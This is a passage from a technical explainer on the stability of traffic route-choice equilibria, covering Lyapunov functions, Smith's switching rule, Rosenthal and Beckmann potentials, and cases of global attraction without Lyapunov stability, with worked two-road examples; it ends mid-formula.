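Consider two identical drivers and two identical roads, A and B, each of which takes 20 minutes for one driver and 25 for two. At one rest point both drivers think the roads equally quick and choose at random. Let w₁ and w₂ be the number of minutes by which each driver believes A to be slower than B. Near this rest point,

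dw₁/dt = −(1/2) w₁ − (5r/4) w₂
dw₂/dt = −(1/2) w₂ − (5r/4) w₁.

If both drivers wrongly believe that A is slower, they meet on B more often than they expected, which corrects their beliefs. The eigenvalue for this shared error is −1/2 − 5r/4, which is always negative. If one driver thinks that A is slower and the other thinks that B is, they mostly take different roads. Each then usually finds the preferred road empty, and the other road occupied on the few days they try it. The eigenvalue for these opposite errors is −1/2 + 5r/4, which is positive when r exceeds 0.4 per minute. At that value, a driver who believes one road is a minute quicker takes it about 60 per cent of the time.

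Above the threshold, the rest point with random choice still exists but is unstable, and two stable rest points appear. When r is 0.6, one driver at these stable points takes A about 93 per cent of the time and the other takes B equally often, or the other way round. This goes beyond Harsanyi's worry that nothing keeps players at the right probabilities, because the drivers' own experience moves them away from those probabilities.

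For any two drivers and two roads, Dumett and Cominetti find that a rest point is stable if

r₁ r₂ δ² p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) < 1,

where p₁ and p₂ are the drivers' probabilities of taking road A, and δ is the delay that a second driver causes on A plus the delay that a second driver causes on B. They obtained the condition from the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, which checks the signs of the real parts without calculating the eigenvalues. Each product p(1 − p) is largest at one half, so a rest point is most at risk where drivers are undecided. There may be one, two or three rest points, although identical drivers can have only one or three. In every case the average motion converges to a rest point from almost all starting estimates.

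The complete analysis covers only two drivers. For larger numbers, Dumett and Cominetti cite an earlier result by Cominetti, Melo and Sorin, which guarantees a single rest point that is reached from any starting point. For N identical drivers, the result applies when (N − 1)r times the largest delay one extra driver can cause is less than 2. In the running example, with 3,000 drivers and a largest delay of 0.6 seconds, r must be below about 0.067 per minute. A driver who believed one road to be a minute quicker would then choose it only 52 per cent of the time. Real drivers are probably more decisive than that, and above the limit the result doesn't establish whether such a rest point exists.

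### Networks with many routes

Calculating every eigenvalue is hard in a large network, and routes on the edge of being used complicate the analysis further. Zhang and Nagurney (1996), in *On the local and global stability of a travel route choice adjustment*, studied a process in which flows adjust in response to costs, but a projection prevents any flow from falling below zero. Without the projection, a rule that kept taking drivers off a slow route would eventually give it a negative number of drivers. The projection also means that the motion can change abruptly when a route empties, which rules out ordinary linearisation there.

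They proved local and global stability by different methods. For global stability they assumed monotone costs, meaning that when drivers shift between routes, the routes that gain flow must not, on balance, become cheaper relative to those that lose it. Because total demand could also vary, they needed a similar assumption about how it responds to travel conditions. For local stability they used what they call a regularity approach, which applies at a "regular equilibrium flow pattern". A condition at one equilibrium can hold even when a condition on costs everywhere fails, as in the car and bus example. When travellers shift from bus to car, both modes become slower, but the bus slows down twice as much, so the car becomes relatively cheaper. Costs therefore aren't monotone and no global result is possible, but two of the equilibria are still locally stable.

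The fixed-demand version, which Nagurney and Zhang published in 1997 as *Projected Dynamical Systems in the Formulation, Stability Analysis, and Computation*, has the traffic equilibria as its rest points. On the two roads it reduces to dx/dt = −(k/2)(45x − 15), so deviations on either side of the equilibrium shrink at a rate of 22.5k. Li and colleagues find the link between the projection and how drivers switch routes "somewhat abstract". They also warn that the terminology can mislead, because Smith used "stability" for what these papers call asymptotic global stability. Iryo and Watling use "stability" to mean local stability.

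### Choosing among several equilibria

If a model has several equilibria, a planner wants to know which of them could last. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) uses local stability to identify them. Commuters pass through a bottleneck on the way to work, either in their own cars or in shared self-driving cars, whose passengers mind the time in the queue less. The operator of the shared cars has a fixed cost, so if a regulator sets the fare equal to the average cost per user, the fare falls as more people share. But as private cars disappear, the queue shortens and sharing loses some of its advantage.

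In their model, the extra cost of sharing compared with driving has the form

A n + F/n − C,

where n is the number of people who share, F is the fixed cost, and A and C depend on the road and the commuters. Take A = 1, F = 1,600 and C = 100 for illustration. Sharing costs 70 more than driving with 10 users, 18 less with 50 users and 16 more with 100. The two cost the same at 20 and at 80 users. There is a third equilibrium at zero, since the first user would have to pay the whole fixed cost.

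Satsukawa and Takayama assume only that commuters move towards the cheaper mode and that movement stops exactly at the equilibria. The equilibria at zero and 80 users are then locally stable, and the one at 20 is unstable. If the regulator imposes average-cost fares when the service has 15 users, the number falls to zero, whereas from 25 it grows to 80. Satsukawa and Takayama therefore propose leaving the fare unregulated at first. A profit-maximising monopolist would attract 50 users in this example, which is well above 20, so the number would grow to 80 once the regulator introduced average-cost fares.

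If the fixed cost rises to 2,500, the equilibria at 20 and 80 merge at 50. The extra cost of sharing becomes (n − 50)²/n, whose value and slope are both zero at 50, so linearisation can no longer determine stability. The extra cost is positive on both sides of 50, so commuters leave the service in either case. From 51 users, the number drifts back to 50, but from 49 it drifts to zero. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, as Satsukawa and Takayama prove by using the sign of the extra cost instead of its slope.

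In their analysis, only the choice of vehicle adjusts over time. It assumes that departure times are already in equilibrium for every division of commuters between the two modes. That assumption may not hold, because Iryo and Watling cite models of departure-time choice in which the only equilibrium is unstable. If departure times kept shifting, commuters would not face the steady costs on which the three equilibria depend.

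## Will drivers reach the equilibrium from any starting point?

Local stability covers only small disturbances. When a new bridge opens or a road reopens after a year, traffic may start far from equilibrium, and a planner who forecasts the equilibrium needs to know whether drivers will get there. An equilibrium x* is globally stable if it is Lyapunov stable and

x(t) → x* as t → ∞ for every admissible starting point x(0).

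On a road network, the admissible states are normally all the ways of dividing the fixed demand among the routes. Some processes need a narrower set. Under pure imitation, for instance, we must exclude states with an empty road.

If one equilibrium is globally stable, the process cannot have another, because traffic that started at the other one would stay there. A set of equilibria can still be globally stable if every path approaches the set and paths that start near it stay near it.

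An equilibrium may not be globally stable even if it is the only one. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out in *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (2009) that most of the games that theorists use to illustrate failure to converge have a unique Nash equilibrium. The two roads in the running example also have only one equilibrium, yet drivers who always take the road that was quicker yesterday never settle into it.

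### Lyapunov functions

We could try to prove global stability by solving the equations of motion from every starting point, but on a large network this is hopeless. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around it, which is to look for a quantity that keeps falling until traffic reaches equilibrium. Mounce and Carey, in *On the convergence of the method of successive averages*, list the conditions that such a function V must meet:

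- V is never negative.
- V is zero at equilibria and nowhere else.
- V falls along the path from every state that isn't an equilibrium.

To see why this is enough, suppose that V levelled off at some value c above zero. Traffic would then stay in states where V is at least c. None of these is an equilibrium, so V falls at all of them, and if the process is continuous, it falls at a rate of at least some m > 0. V would then drop below zero after V(0)/m days, which is impossible. So V must go to zero, and traffic must approach the set of equilibria. A path that starts near the set also stays near it, because V starts small and cannot rise.

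The squared distance from the equilibrium split works as V when there are only two roads. With many routes, the flows on some of them may move away from their equilibrium values for a while even as traffic as a whole settles down, and finding a suitable V is the hard part of the proof.

### Potentials

Some games come with such a function. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal found it in 1973 for games in which finitely many players share roads or other resources. For each road, add up the travel times with one driver, with two drivers and so on up to the actual number, and then add the totals for all the roads:

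P = [T₁(1) + … + T₁(n₁)] + [T₂(1) + … + T₂(n₂)].

If a driver switches from road 1 to road 2, P loses the driver's old travel time, T₁(n₁), and gains the new one, T₂(n₂ + 1). P therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's travel time. A function with this property is called a potential.

Here are the values for three drivers, when road 1 takes 10 + 10n₁ minutes and road 2 takes 10 + 5n₂.

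| Drivers on road 1 | Drivers on road 2 | Potential P | Best switch for a single driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 + 20 + 25 = 60 | to road 1, saving 5 minutes |
| 1 | 2 | 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 | to road 2, saving 10 minutes |
| 3 | 0 | 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 | to road 2, saving 25 minutes |

If drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain, P falls with every switch, so no arrangement of drivers can occur twice. There are finitely many arrangements, so the switching must end. It can only end at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. The argument works on any network, because the time on a route is the sum of the times on its links. If there are several equilibria, the argument doesn't show which one drivers will reach. With five drivers on these roads, the two Nash equilibria found earlier both have a potential of 110, and which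 one drivers reach depends on the starting point.

For a continuum of drivers, an integral replaces the sum. Beckmann and colleagues had already used it in the 1950s to characterise the equilibrium. In the running example it is

B(x) = ∫₀ˣ (10 + 30s) ds + ∫₀¹⁻ˣ (10 + 15s) ds = 10 + 15x² + 7.5(1 − x)².

Its slope is 45x − 15, the number of minutes by which road 1 is slower than road 2. So B falls whenever drivers move from the slower road to the quicker one, and it stops falling only where the roads take equally long. Its minimum is 15, at x = 1/3. It is 15.625 at an even split, 17.5 if everyone uses road 2 and 25 if everyone uses road 1. (With 3,000 separate drivers, Rosenthal's potential divided by the number of drivers is higher than B at the equilibrium by only a fifth of a second.)

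This proves that the equilibrium is globally stable under Smith's rule. With k again equal to 0.01, if all 3,000 drivers start on road 1, the number there falls to 1,100 in about 13 days. If they all start on road 2, road 1 has 900 drivers within a week.

On a network, B is a sum of such integrals over all the links. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022) states that B can be used if the time on each link depends only on the flow on that link and never falls as that flow rises, in which case the Wardrop equilibria are the solutions of a convex minimisation problem.

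The potential B can be used to prove convergence for many adjustment rules. Let Xᵢ be the flow on route i and Cᵢ its cost, which here is its travel time. The rate of change of B is the sum of Cᵢ dXᵢ/dt over all routes. This is negative whenever the routes that gain drivers are, on balance, quicker than those that lose them, a property Hofbauer and Sandholm call positive correlation. If a rule has this property and comes to rest only at equilibria, traffic converges from every starting point, however fast drivers switch and whichever of several quicker routes they prefer. *A Nonlinear Pairwise Swapping Dynamics to Model the Selfish Rerouting Evolutionary Game* (2013), for example, uses the same integral to prove convergence for a nonlinear rule of switching between pairs of routes. Jin calls this integral the potential energy of a traffic process.

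### Roads that delay each other unequally

The travel time on a road often depends on traffic elsewhere. For example, drivers on a side road wait for traffic on the main road, which doesn't wait for them. Boyce and colleagues explain that a single minimisation problem can still describe the equilibrium if such effects are symmetric, meaning that each road's traffic affects the other's travel time in the same way. This approach fails without symmetry, but Michael Smith in 1979 and Stella Dafermos in 1980 developed an alternative that doesn't require it.

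Suppose three roads join the same two towns, and that drivers on each road have to give way to traffic from one of the others. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of drivers on the roads, let the times in minutes be

road 1: 10 + 30x₁ + 6x₂
road 2: 10 + 30x₂ + 6x₃
road 3: 10 + 30x₃ + 6x₁.

No potential exists here. If everyone starts on road 1 and drivers move one by one to road 2, the first saves 30 minutes and the last loses 24, so the average saving is three minutes. Moving everyone from road 2 to road 3 saves another three minutes on average, and so does moving everyone from road 3 back to road 1. A potential would have to fall by nine minutes per driver over the whole cycle, but it would also have to be unchanged because traffic is back where it started.

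These costs are monotone, however. In symbols, the condition from the last section is that, for any two divisions of traffic X and Y,

Σᵢ (Cᵢ(X) − Cᵢ(Y))(Xᵢ − Yᵢ) ≥ 0.

On the three roads, the sum is 27 times the sum of the squared differences in the shares. It is positive unless all the differences are zero, despite the lack of symmetry, because a road's own traffic slows it down much more than the crossing traffic does. On the original two roads, the sum is 45(x − y)², where x and y are the two shares on road 1 being compared.

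If the sum is positive whenever X and Y differ, the costs are strictly monotone and there can be only one equilibrium. Suppose X and Y were two different equilibria. With costs fixed at their values under X, dividing traffic as in Y would not reduce the average cost, and the same is true with X and Y exchanged. Adding these two conditions shows that the sum is zero or negative, which contradicts strict monotonicity. On the three roads, the only equilibrium has a third of the drivers on each road, and every trip takes 22 minutes.

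Hofbauer and Sandholm note that strict monotonicity is also more robust than a potential. A potential exists only if certain effects are exactly equal, so a slight change in the travel-time formulas can destroy it, while strict monotonicity is a strict inequality and still holds after a small enough change.

### Smith's theorem

Without a potential, we need another function that decreases as drivers switch routes. In *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, Smith (1984) found one for his switching rule and proved that traffic converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria if costs are monotone and there are no explicit capacity limits.

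Under this rule, drivers leave route i for a quicker route j between the same places at the rate

Mᵢⱼ = Xᵢ (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)₊,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The rule has no speed constant here because we can choose the unit of time to make it one. The Lyapunov function is

V = Σ Xᵢ (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)₊²,

with the sum taken over all ordered pairs of routes between the same places. V multiplies the flow on each route by the square of what a driver there could save by switching. It is zero exactly when nobody is on a route that is slower than another, which is Wardrop's condition. We can compute it from current flows and times without knowing where the equilibrium is.

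| Drivers on road 1 | Time on road 1 minus time on road 2 | Beckmann's integral B | Smith's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 17.5 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 1.5 | 15.025 | 0.825 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 15.625 | 28.1 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 25 | 900 |

V changes over time because costs change and because drivers move. By the product rule, we can work out these two effects separately and add them.

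Take the effect of changing costs. With flows held fixed, V changes at the rate

Σ 2Xᵢ (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)₊ (dCᵢ/dt − dCⱼ/dt) = 2 Σ Mᵢⱼ (dCᵢ/dt − dCⱼ/dt).

If we collect everything that multiplies dCᵢ/dt, we get the drivers leaving route i minus those joining it, which is −dXᵢ/dt. The whole expression is therefore

−2 Σᵢ (dCᵢ/dt)(dXᵢ/dt).

This is never positive when costs are monotone. By the definition of monotonicity, if we take the traffic at two moments very close together and multiply the changes in cost by the changes in flow, the products cannot add up to less than zero.

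Now take the effect of drivers moving while costs stay fixed. Let Dᵢ be the sum of (Cᵢ − Cq)₊² over all routes q between the same places, so that V is the sum of Xᵢ Dᵢ. Each driver who moves from i to j replaces Dᵢ with Dⱼ, and V changes at the rate

Σ Mᵢⱼ (Dⱼ − Dᵢ).

Drivers move from route i to route j only if j is quicker. Any route quicker than j is then quicker than i by even more, so every term in Dⱼ is at most as large as the matching term in Dᵢ. For route j, the term in Dᵢ is (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)² and the term in Dⱼ is zero. Dⱼ is therefore smaller than Dᵢ by at least (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)².

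Adding the two effects gives the bound that Mounce and Carey state:

dV/dt ≤ −Σ Xᵢ (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)₊³.

The right-hand side is negative unless traffic is at a Wardrop equilibrium. V meets all three of Lyapunov's conditions, so it goes to zero and traffic converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria.

We can check this on the two roads at an even split, with k at 0.01. V starts at 28.1, and road 1 is 7.5 minutes slower than road 2. Drivers leave road 1 at a rate of about 112 a day, which narrows the gap by 1.7 minutes a day. The narrowing gap lowers V at a rate of 12.7 a day, and the falling number of drivers on road 1 lowers it by another 2.1 a day.

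The theorem guarantees convergence to a set because there may be many equilibria, for instance when different route flows produce the same traffic on every link. Mounce notes in *Existence, uniqueness and stability of equilibrium in dynamic traffic networks* that the link flows at equilibrium are unique if each link's cost strictly increases with its own flow.

### What happens without the two conditions

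The proof uses monotonicity only to ensure that changing costs don't raise V. It would still work if costs didn't respond to traffic at all, because V also falls when drivers move to quicker routes. But if costs aren't monotone, as with the car and the bus, changing costs can raise V faster than travellers lower it by switching.

The absence of capacity limits matters because the rule must be able to send drivers to any quicker route. Suppose road 2 can take only 1,800 of the 3,000 drivers. When it is full, the other 1,200 are on road 1, where the trip takes 22 minutes, compared with 19 on road 2. Drivers on road 1 would like to switch but can't, so V stays at 3.6 and traffic remains in a state that doesn't satisfy Wardrop's condition. A formula in which travel time rises steeply as a road fills up doesn't cause this problem, as long as it gives a finite time for every possible division of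 traffic and has no jumps or kinks.

Real queues usually form when too many cars arrive at a bottleneck, and the delay depends on when they arrive. Mounce studies a model in which traffic varies within the day and drivers revise their routes from one day to the next. The state of traffic is then the pattern of flows over the whole day, and V becomes an integral over that day. If each route passes through at most one congested bottleneck, and no bottleneck's capacity falls during the day, costs are monotone and the proof still holds. For some cases of falling capacity, Mounce restores the proof by weighting each moment of the day with an exponential factor.

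If routes pass through several bottlenecks, costs are generally not monotone, and Mounce cites a simple network in which V is no longer a Lyapunov function. This doesn't prove that traffic fails to converge, since another function might work. But Mounce warns that networks with several origins and destinations may have separate equilibria, each with its own basin of attraction, in which case the equilibrium drivers reach depends on where they start.

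### Other ways of switching

Smith's theorem covers only one rule, and nobody knows whether drivers follow it. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the result to several other rules. They call a game stable if its payoffs, which are the negative of costs, satisfy the monotonicity condition. "Stable" here describes the payoffs, not a particular equilibrium. They say such games have "self-defeating externalities", because when people switch options, the payoff of the option they join never rises by more than the payoff of the option they leave.

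A potential works as a Lyapunov function for every rule with positive correlation, but a stable game without a potential needs a different Lyapunov function for each rule. The table below gives four of these functions in terms of travel time, with their values when drivers split evenly between the two roads.

| Rule | What drivers do | Quantity that falls | Value at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
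| Smith | move to any quicker route, at a rate proportional to the saving | half of Smith's V | 14.1 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | move to routes quicker than the average trip, at a rate proportional to that advantage | half the sum of squared advantages over the average | 7.0 |
| Best response | reconsider at a steady rate and take the quickest route | average time minus quickest time | 3.75 |
| Projection | adjust flows directly in response to costs, without letting any fall below zero | squared distance from equilibrium | 0.056 |

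The best-response rule is similar to taking the road that was quicker yesterday, except that only a small share of drivers reconsider at any moment. If drivers reconsider at a rate of 10 per cent a day, traffic moves from an even split to the equilibrium in about four days and stays there.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that positive correlation isn't enough to guarantee that players reach equilibrium in stable games. Their counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, played against random opponents, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. At the only equilibrium, a third of the players choose each option. Players move towards options that do better than average, but they rarely move to an option while the one it beats is doing well. For example, they rarely move to rock while scissors is doing well. From many starting points, the shares of players choosing each option circle the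 equilibrium for ever.

In a stable game, a small step in the direction of the payoffs never leads away from equilibrium. But positive correlation allows the actual movement to deviate from that direction by any angle less than a right angle. If it keeps deviating outwards, the shares don't converge. In a game with a potential, this doesn't matter, because every permitted direction improves the potential.

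Hofbauer and Sandholm rule out the problem with a condition called integrability, which requires the switching rates to be the slopes of a single function. The simplest way to meet it is to have the rate of switching to a route depend only on that route's advantage over the average trip. For rules that compare pairs of routes, such as Smith's, they instead let the rate depend on the saving and on the route a driver joins, but not on the route the driver leaves. Otherwise drivers on a fairly good route might be much more alert than drivers on a bad one, and the good route could lose drivers faster. These conditions are plausible for drivers who only compare travel times, but establishing them would take evidence about real drivers.

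Hofbauer and Sandholm report weaker results for imitation and the projection rule. Under both, traffic converges if costs are strictly monotone, but imitation also requires every route to have some drivers at the start. If the monotonicity sum is always zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is only Lyapunov stable and the shares may keep circling it.

### Drivers who misjudge travel times

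At a stochastic user equilibrium, the routes in use generally take different times, so Smith's V isn't zero there. Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, adapt the method to logit choice. They compare the actual ratio of drivers on two routes with the ratio that logit choice would produce at current travel times. Drivers move away from whichever route has too many. With r again measuring how sharply choice responds to cost, the rule is the same as Smith's except that

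Cᵢ + (1/r) ln Xᵢ

replaces Cᵢ. Nobody on the road is supposed to perceive the logarithm of the traffic. Smith and Watling stress that it describes how the whole population adjusts, given the errors its members make.

At the Wardrop equilibrium both roads take 20 minutes, so logit choice would put half the drivers on each. But road 2 has twice as many drivers as road 1, and if r is 1 per minute, the logarithms make road 2 appear 0.69 minutes worse. Drivers therefore move to road 1 until it has about 1,042. Road 1 is then 38 seconds slower, which cancels the remaining difference from the logarithms.

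Because the logarithm rises with the flow, adding it to monotone costs keeps them monotone, and Smith's argument applies to the new costs. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the process has to start with some traffic on every route. Smith and Watling use V to prove that no route empties later. If the flow on one route came close to zero while another route between the same places stayed busy, the difference between their logarithms would become so large that V would exceed its starting value. Since V cannot rise, the flow on every route stays above some positive minimum. Traffic then converges to the unique stochastic user equilibrium from any start with all routes in use. *Global stability of day-to-day dynamics for schedule-based Markovian transit assignment* (2023) uses a Lyapunov function in a similar way for public transport passengers who may have to queue to board.

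Smith and Watling's result holds for any positive r. In Dumett and Cominetti's model, r had to stay below a threshold because two drivers who learned only from their own trips could settle into opposite habits. Such habits can't form in Smith and Watling's model, which treats everyone travelling between the same two places as a single population that responds to current travel times on all the routes.

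## Why does global stability imply local stability?

Both local and global stability require Lyapunov stability. Local stability also requires convergence from nearby admissible starting points, while global stability requires it from all admissible starting points. Since these include the nearby ones, global stability implies local stability.

*Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (2012) defines global stability in these two parts. Hofbauer and Sigmund do too, but for imitation they require convergence only from states in which every option used at the equilibrium has some users. The argument still works because every state close enough to the equilibrium meets this condition. For example, with 990 drivers on road 1, neither road is empty.

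Convergence from everywhere ensures that traffic returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, but only Lyapunov stability limits how far traffic may stray on the way back. Without Lyapunov stability, ten extra cars on road 1 could lead to months of worsening jams before traffic returned to the equilibrium.

### Returning the long way round

The mathematician John Milnor gives a simple example in his lecture notes, Stony Brook University's *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001). Positions on a circle run from 0 to 1, and 1 is the same point as 0. At each step, a point at position s moves to

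s + sin²(πs)/10.

The added term is zero at position 0 and positive everywhere else, so 0 is the only fixed point and every other point moves forwards. Points can't jump past position 1, because the formula gives a value below 1 whenever s is below 1. Every path therefore climbs towards 1, which is the same point as 0.

We can picture the circle as a clock face with the fixed point at twelve. If the minute hand starts at one minute to twelve, it moves forward to twelve. If it starts at one minute past, it also ends at twelve, but first it goes round the whole face, taking about 120 steps to reach one minute to twelve. However little past twelve the hand starts, it passes through the bottom half of the clock, so the fixed point isn't Lyapunov stable even though it attracts every path.

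The hand also takes longer to return the closer to twelve it starts. From a ten-billionth of the way round, it needs about ten billion steps to reach the opposite side. The Stony Brook University notes prove that a fixed point is locally stable exactly when there is some region around it such that, for any distance we choose, all paths from that region are within that distance of the fixed point after some common time. On the clock, every path eventually returns to twelve, but there is no common time by which all of them are close to it.

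### The optional public goods game

The same thing can happen when people imitate each other. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, studied a large population from which chance repeatedly selects N people and offers them a joint investment. Each person follows one of three strategies:

- Cooperators take part and pay one unit into a common pot.
- Defectors take part and pay nothing.
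- Loners stay out and receive a small fixed income.

The pot grows by a multiplication factor, and all participants share it equally. If only one person is willing to take part, there is no investment and that person gets the loner's income. From time to time people compare their payoff with a randomly chosen person's, and they may copy that person's strategy if that person's payoff is higher.

In one case that Hauert and colleagues plot, N is 5, the factor is 1.8 and loners receive 0.5. Two paired cooperators each earn 0.8, because their two units become 3.6. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 0.1 and the defector earns 0.9. Two defectors earn nothing.

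*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors. When most people cooperate, defecting earns more, since in a group of five a cooperator gets back only 0.36 of the unit they contribute. When most people defect, the common pool is nearly empty, so staying out earns more. When most people stay out, the few who take part usually meet in pairs, and if they are mainly cooperators, they earn more than those who stay out, and others copy them.

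Let z be the share of loners in the population and f the share of cooperators among those who take part. With the numbers above, the equations of motion are

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)
dz/dt = (0.5 − 0.8f) z(1 − z)(1 − z⁴),

where F(z) is the amount by which defectors earn more than cooperators on average. When the factor is 2 or less, F is always positive, because even in a pair a cooperator gets back no more than the unit paid in. So f can only fall. While f is above 0.625, taking part pays better than staying out and the number of loners falls. Once f drops below 0.625, the number of loners rises again.

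Hauert and colleagues found a quantity that stays constant along each path, so we can calculate the path without simulating it. Suppose one person in a hundred takes part at first, and 99 per cent of those participants are cooperators.

| Share of population taking part | Cooperators among them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 53% (the peak) | 62.5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 6.5% |

After that, the population approaches the state in which everyone is a loner. Earlier on the same path, only one person in a thousand takes part, and about 99.5 per cent of participants cooperate. If we trace the path back far enough, it gets as close to the all-loners state as we like. So an arbitrarily small disturbance can lead to more than half the population taking part. Hauert and colleagues conclude that the all-loners state "is not Lyapunov stable", although every path that starts with all three strategies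 present converges to it.

That last condition matters because, without defectors, cooperators take over the whole population permanently. The all-loners state therefore attracts all populations with all three strategies, but not every state near it, so the circle map is the cleaner example of the gap. The result also depends on the factor. When it is above 2, cooperating in a pair gives a higher payoff than defecting, so cooperators can recover when most people stay out. Paths with all three strategies then circle an equilibrium where all three survive, instead of converging to all-loners.

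### Why two roads are safe

The gap can't arise on the two roads if drivers adjust continuously in response to the current split. The state of traffic is then a single number x between 0 and 1, and x follows an equation dx/dt = f(x), where f is continuous and each starting point has only one path.

Suppose the equilibrium x* attracts all paths that start in some interval around it, and take a starting point in this interval above x*. If x rose at first, it would have to pass through its starting value again on the way down to x*. But f has only one sign at that value, so x can't rise from it at one time and fall from it at another. It must therefore fall from the beginning, and for the same reason it can never turn back up. It can't overshoot either, because a path that reached x* would stay there. The same argument works from below, so the distance from equilibrium never grows. Traffic that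 starts inside the interval and within 50 drivers of the equilibrium therefore stays within 50 drivers of it.

This argument fails on the circle because a point can return to its starting position without reversing direction. It also fails if drivers have memories, since the state then includes what they remember as well as the current split.

When drivers adjust once a day, traffic can jump over the equilibrium, so the proof needs another step. The result still holds if tomorrow's split is a continuous function of today's. Sedaghat's *The Impossibility of Unstable, Globally Attracting Fixed Points for Continuous Mappings* (1997) presents the theorem for a fixed point that attracts from everywhere, and Bielefeld University's *Optimisation and Dynamics* (2015) proves a version that requires attraction only from a region around the point.

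The proof starts from the fact that no split in this region except the equilibrium can recur, since traffic would then repeat the same cycle for ever and never converge. It follows that a path starting above the equilibrium can never rise above its starting value. If one such path were above its starting value after n days, every path starting above the equilibrium would be too, because by continuity a change from rising to falling would require some split in between to recur exactly after n days. These paths would then move further from the equilibrium every n days and could not converge. By the same argument, a path starting below the equilibrium can never fall below its starting value.

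Now suppose road 1 has 1,050 drivers one day and 970 the next. From then on, it always has strictly between 970 and 1,050 drivers, because the path has already been at both values. The driver counts before and after a jump therefore bound all later counts. Since the rule is continuous, starting close enough to the equilibrium makes the first jump as small as we like, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable.

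Without continuity, global stability need not imply local stability. For example, a navigation app might assign each of 3,000 drivers a road every day. If road 1 had more than 1,000 drivers yesterday but not all 3,000, the app sends everyone to road 1. Otherwise, it sends exactly 1,000 drivers there. Traffic reaches the equilibrium of 1,000 drivers on road 1 within two days from any starting point, but a single extra driver on road 1 puts all 3,000 there the next day, before traffic returns to equilibrium.

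Continuous rules can have the same defect in more than one dimension. A map of the plane from Bielefeld University works much like the clock. A path that starts at an angle of 0.01 radians past the fixed point is almost on the opposite side after three steps. *Global Attractivity Without Stability for Liénard Type Systems* (Mureşan, 2001) traces the first continuous-time example in the plane to Krasovskii in 1953. It gives conditions under which all paths turn clockwise and end at the origin, although some leave it, travel a fixed distance away and come back. With three roads between two towns, the state of traffic is a point in a triangle, so the number of dimensions no longer rules out such behaviour.

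### What a Lyapunov function adds

On larger networks, a Lyapunov function V, such as Smith's, establishes local stability as well as global stability. Since V can't rise, it limits how far traffic can stray on its way to equilibrium.

Suppose we want road 1 in the two-road example to stay between 900 and 1,100 drivers. Smith's V is 1.575 at 900 drivers and 0.825 at 1,100, so traffic can't leave this band without V reaching at least 0.825. V is 0.76 at 930 drivers and 0.39 at 1,070, and it is never higher than 0.76 in between. Traffic that starts within 70 drivers of the equilibrium therefore never gets more than 100 away from it, because that would require V to rise.

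With many routes, the boundary of the permitted region is a surface instead of two points. If V is continuous, it has a smallest value m on that surface, and m is positive because the surface contains no equilibrium. V is below m near the equilibrium, so no path that starts near the equilibrium can cross the surface.

The clock has no continuous Lyapunov function. Such a function would be close to zero just past twelve and have a positive minimum on the bottom half of the face. It would therefore have to rise as a hand moved from just past twelve to the bottom half, but a Lyapunov function can't rise as the hand moves.

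### When there are many equilibria

A globally stable set of equilibria is also locally stable, by the same argument as for a single equilibrium, if we measure distance to the nearest member of the set. But convergence to a set from everywhere is an even weaker guarantee than convergence to a point, and it doesn't ensure stability even when the state moves along a line. In the car and bus example, every path ends at one of the three equilibria. A town that starts with 51 per cent of travellers in cars is close to the equilibrium at one half, but on its way to all-car it passes through 75 per cent, which is far from all three equilibria, so the set is not Lyapunov stable.

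Traffic networks often have a continuous range of equilibria, because different route flows can produce the same link flows. Li and colleagues examine a network with ten travellers and two stages. Links 1 and 2 lead from the origin to a midpoint, and links 3 and 4 lead from there to the destination. At equilibrium, six travellers use link 1 and four use link 2, while three use link 3 and seven use link 4. These numbers don't determine how many travellers use each route. The shares of travellers on routes 1–3, 2–4, 1–4 and 2–3 can be 0.3 − λ, 0.4 − λ, 0.3 + λ and λ respectively, for any λ from 0 to 0.3.

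| Route | Travellers if λ = 0 | If λ = 0.12 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1, then 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Link 2, then 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Link 1, then 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Link 2, then 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |

Suppose traffic is at λ = 0 and a disturbance makes two travellers change only their second link. One who used links 1 and 3 now uses 1 and 4, and one who used links 2 and 4 now uses 2 and 3. Each link carries as many travellers as before, so all four routes still take equally long. Under Smith's rule, nobody moves back, so the change in route shares is permanent.

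Li and colleagues tested this with their own process, in which travellers add up each route's travel times on all previous days and apply logit choice to the totals. They drew 2,000 sets of initial preferences at random and ran the process from each. They compared the final states by their entropy, which is higher when travellers are spread more evenly over the routes. The entropies ranged from 10.77 to 12.84, so the runs did not all reach the same final state. The highest entropy came from starting with no initial preferences, which led to λ = 0.12.

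The structure of the network explains why the starting point has a lasting effect. The first two routes in the table together contain each link once, and so do the last two. On any day, the times on the first two routes therefore add up to the same total as the times on the last two, whatever the traffic. Daily experience adds equally to both sides and can't change the difference between them. With logit choice, this means that the ratio

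(share of 1–3 × share of 2–4) / (share of 1–4 × share of 2–3)

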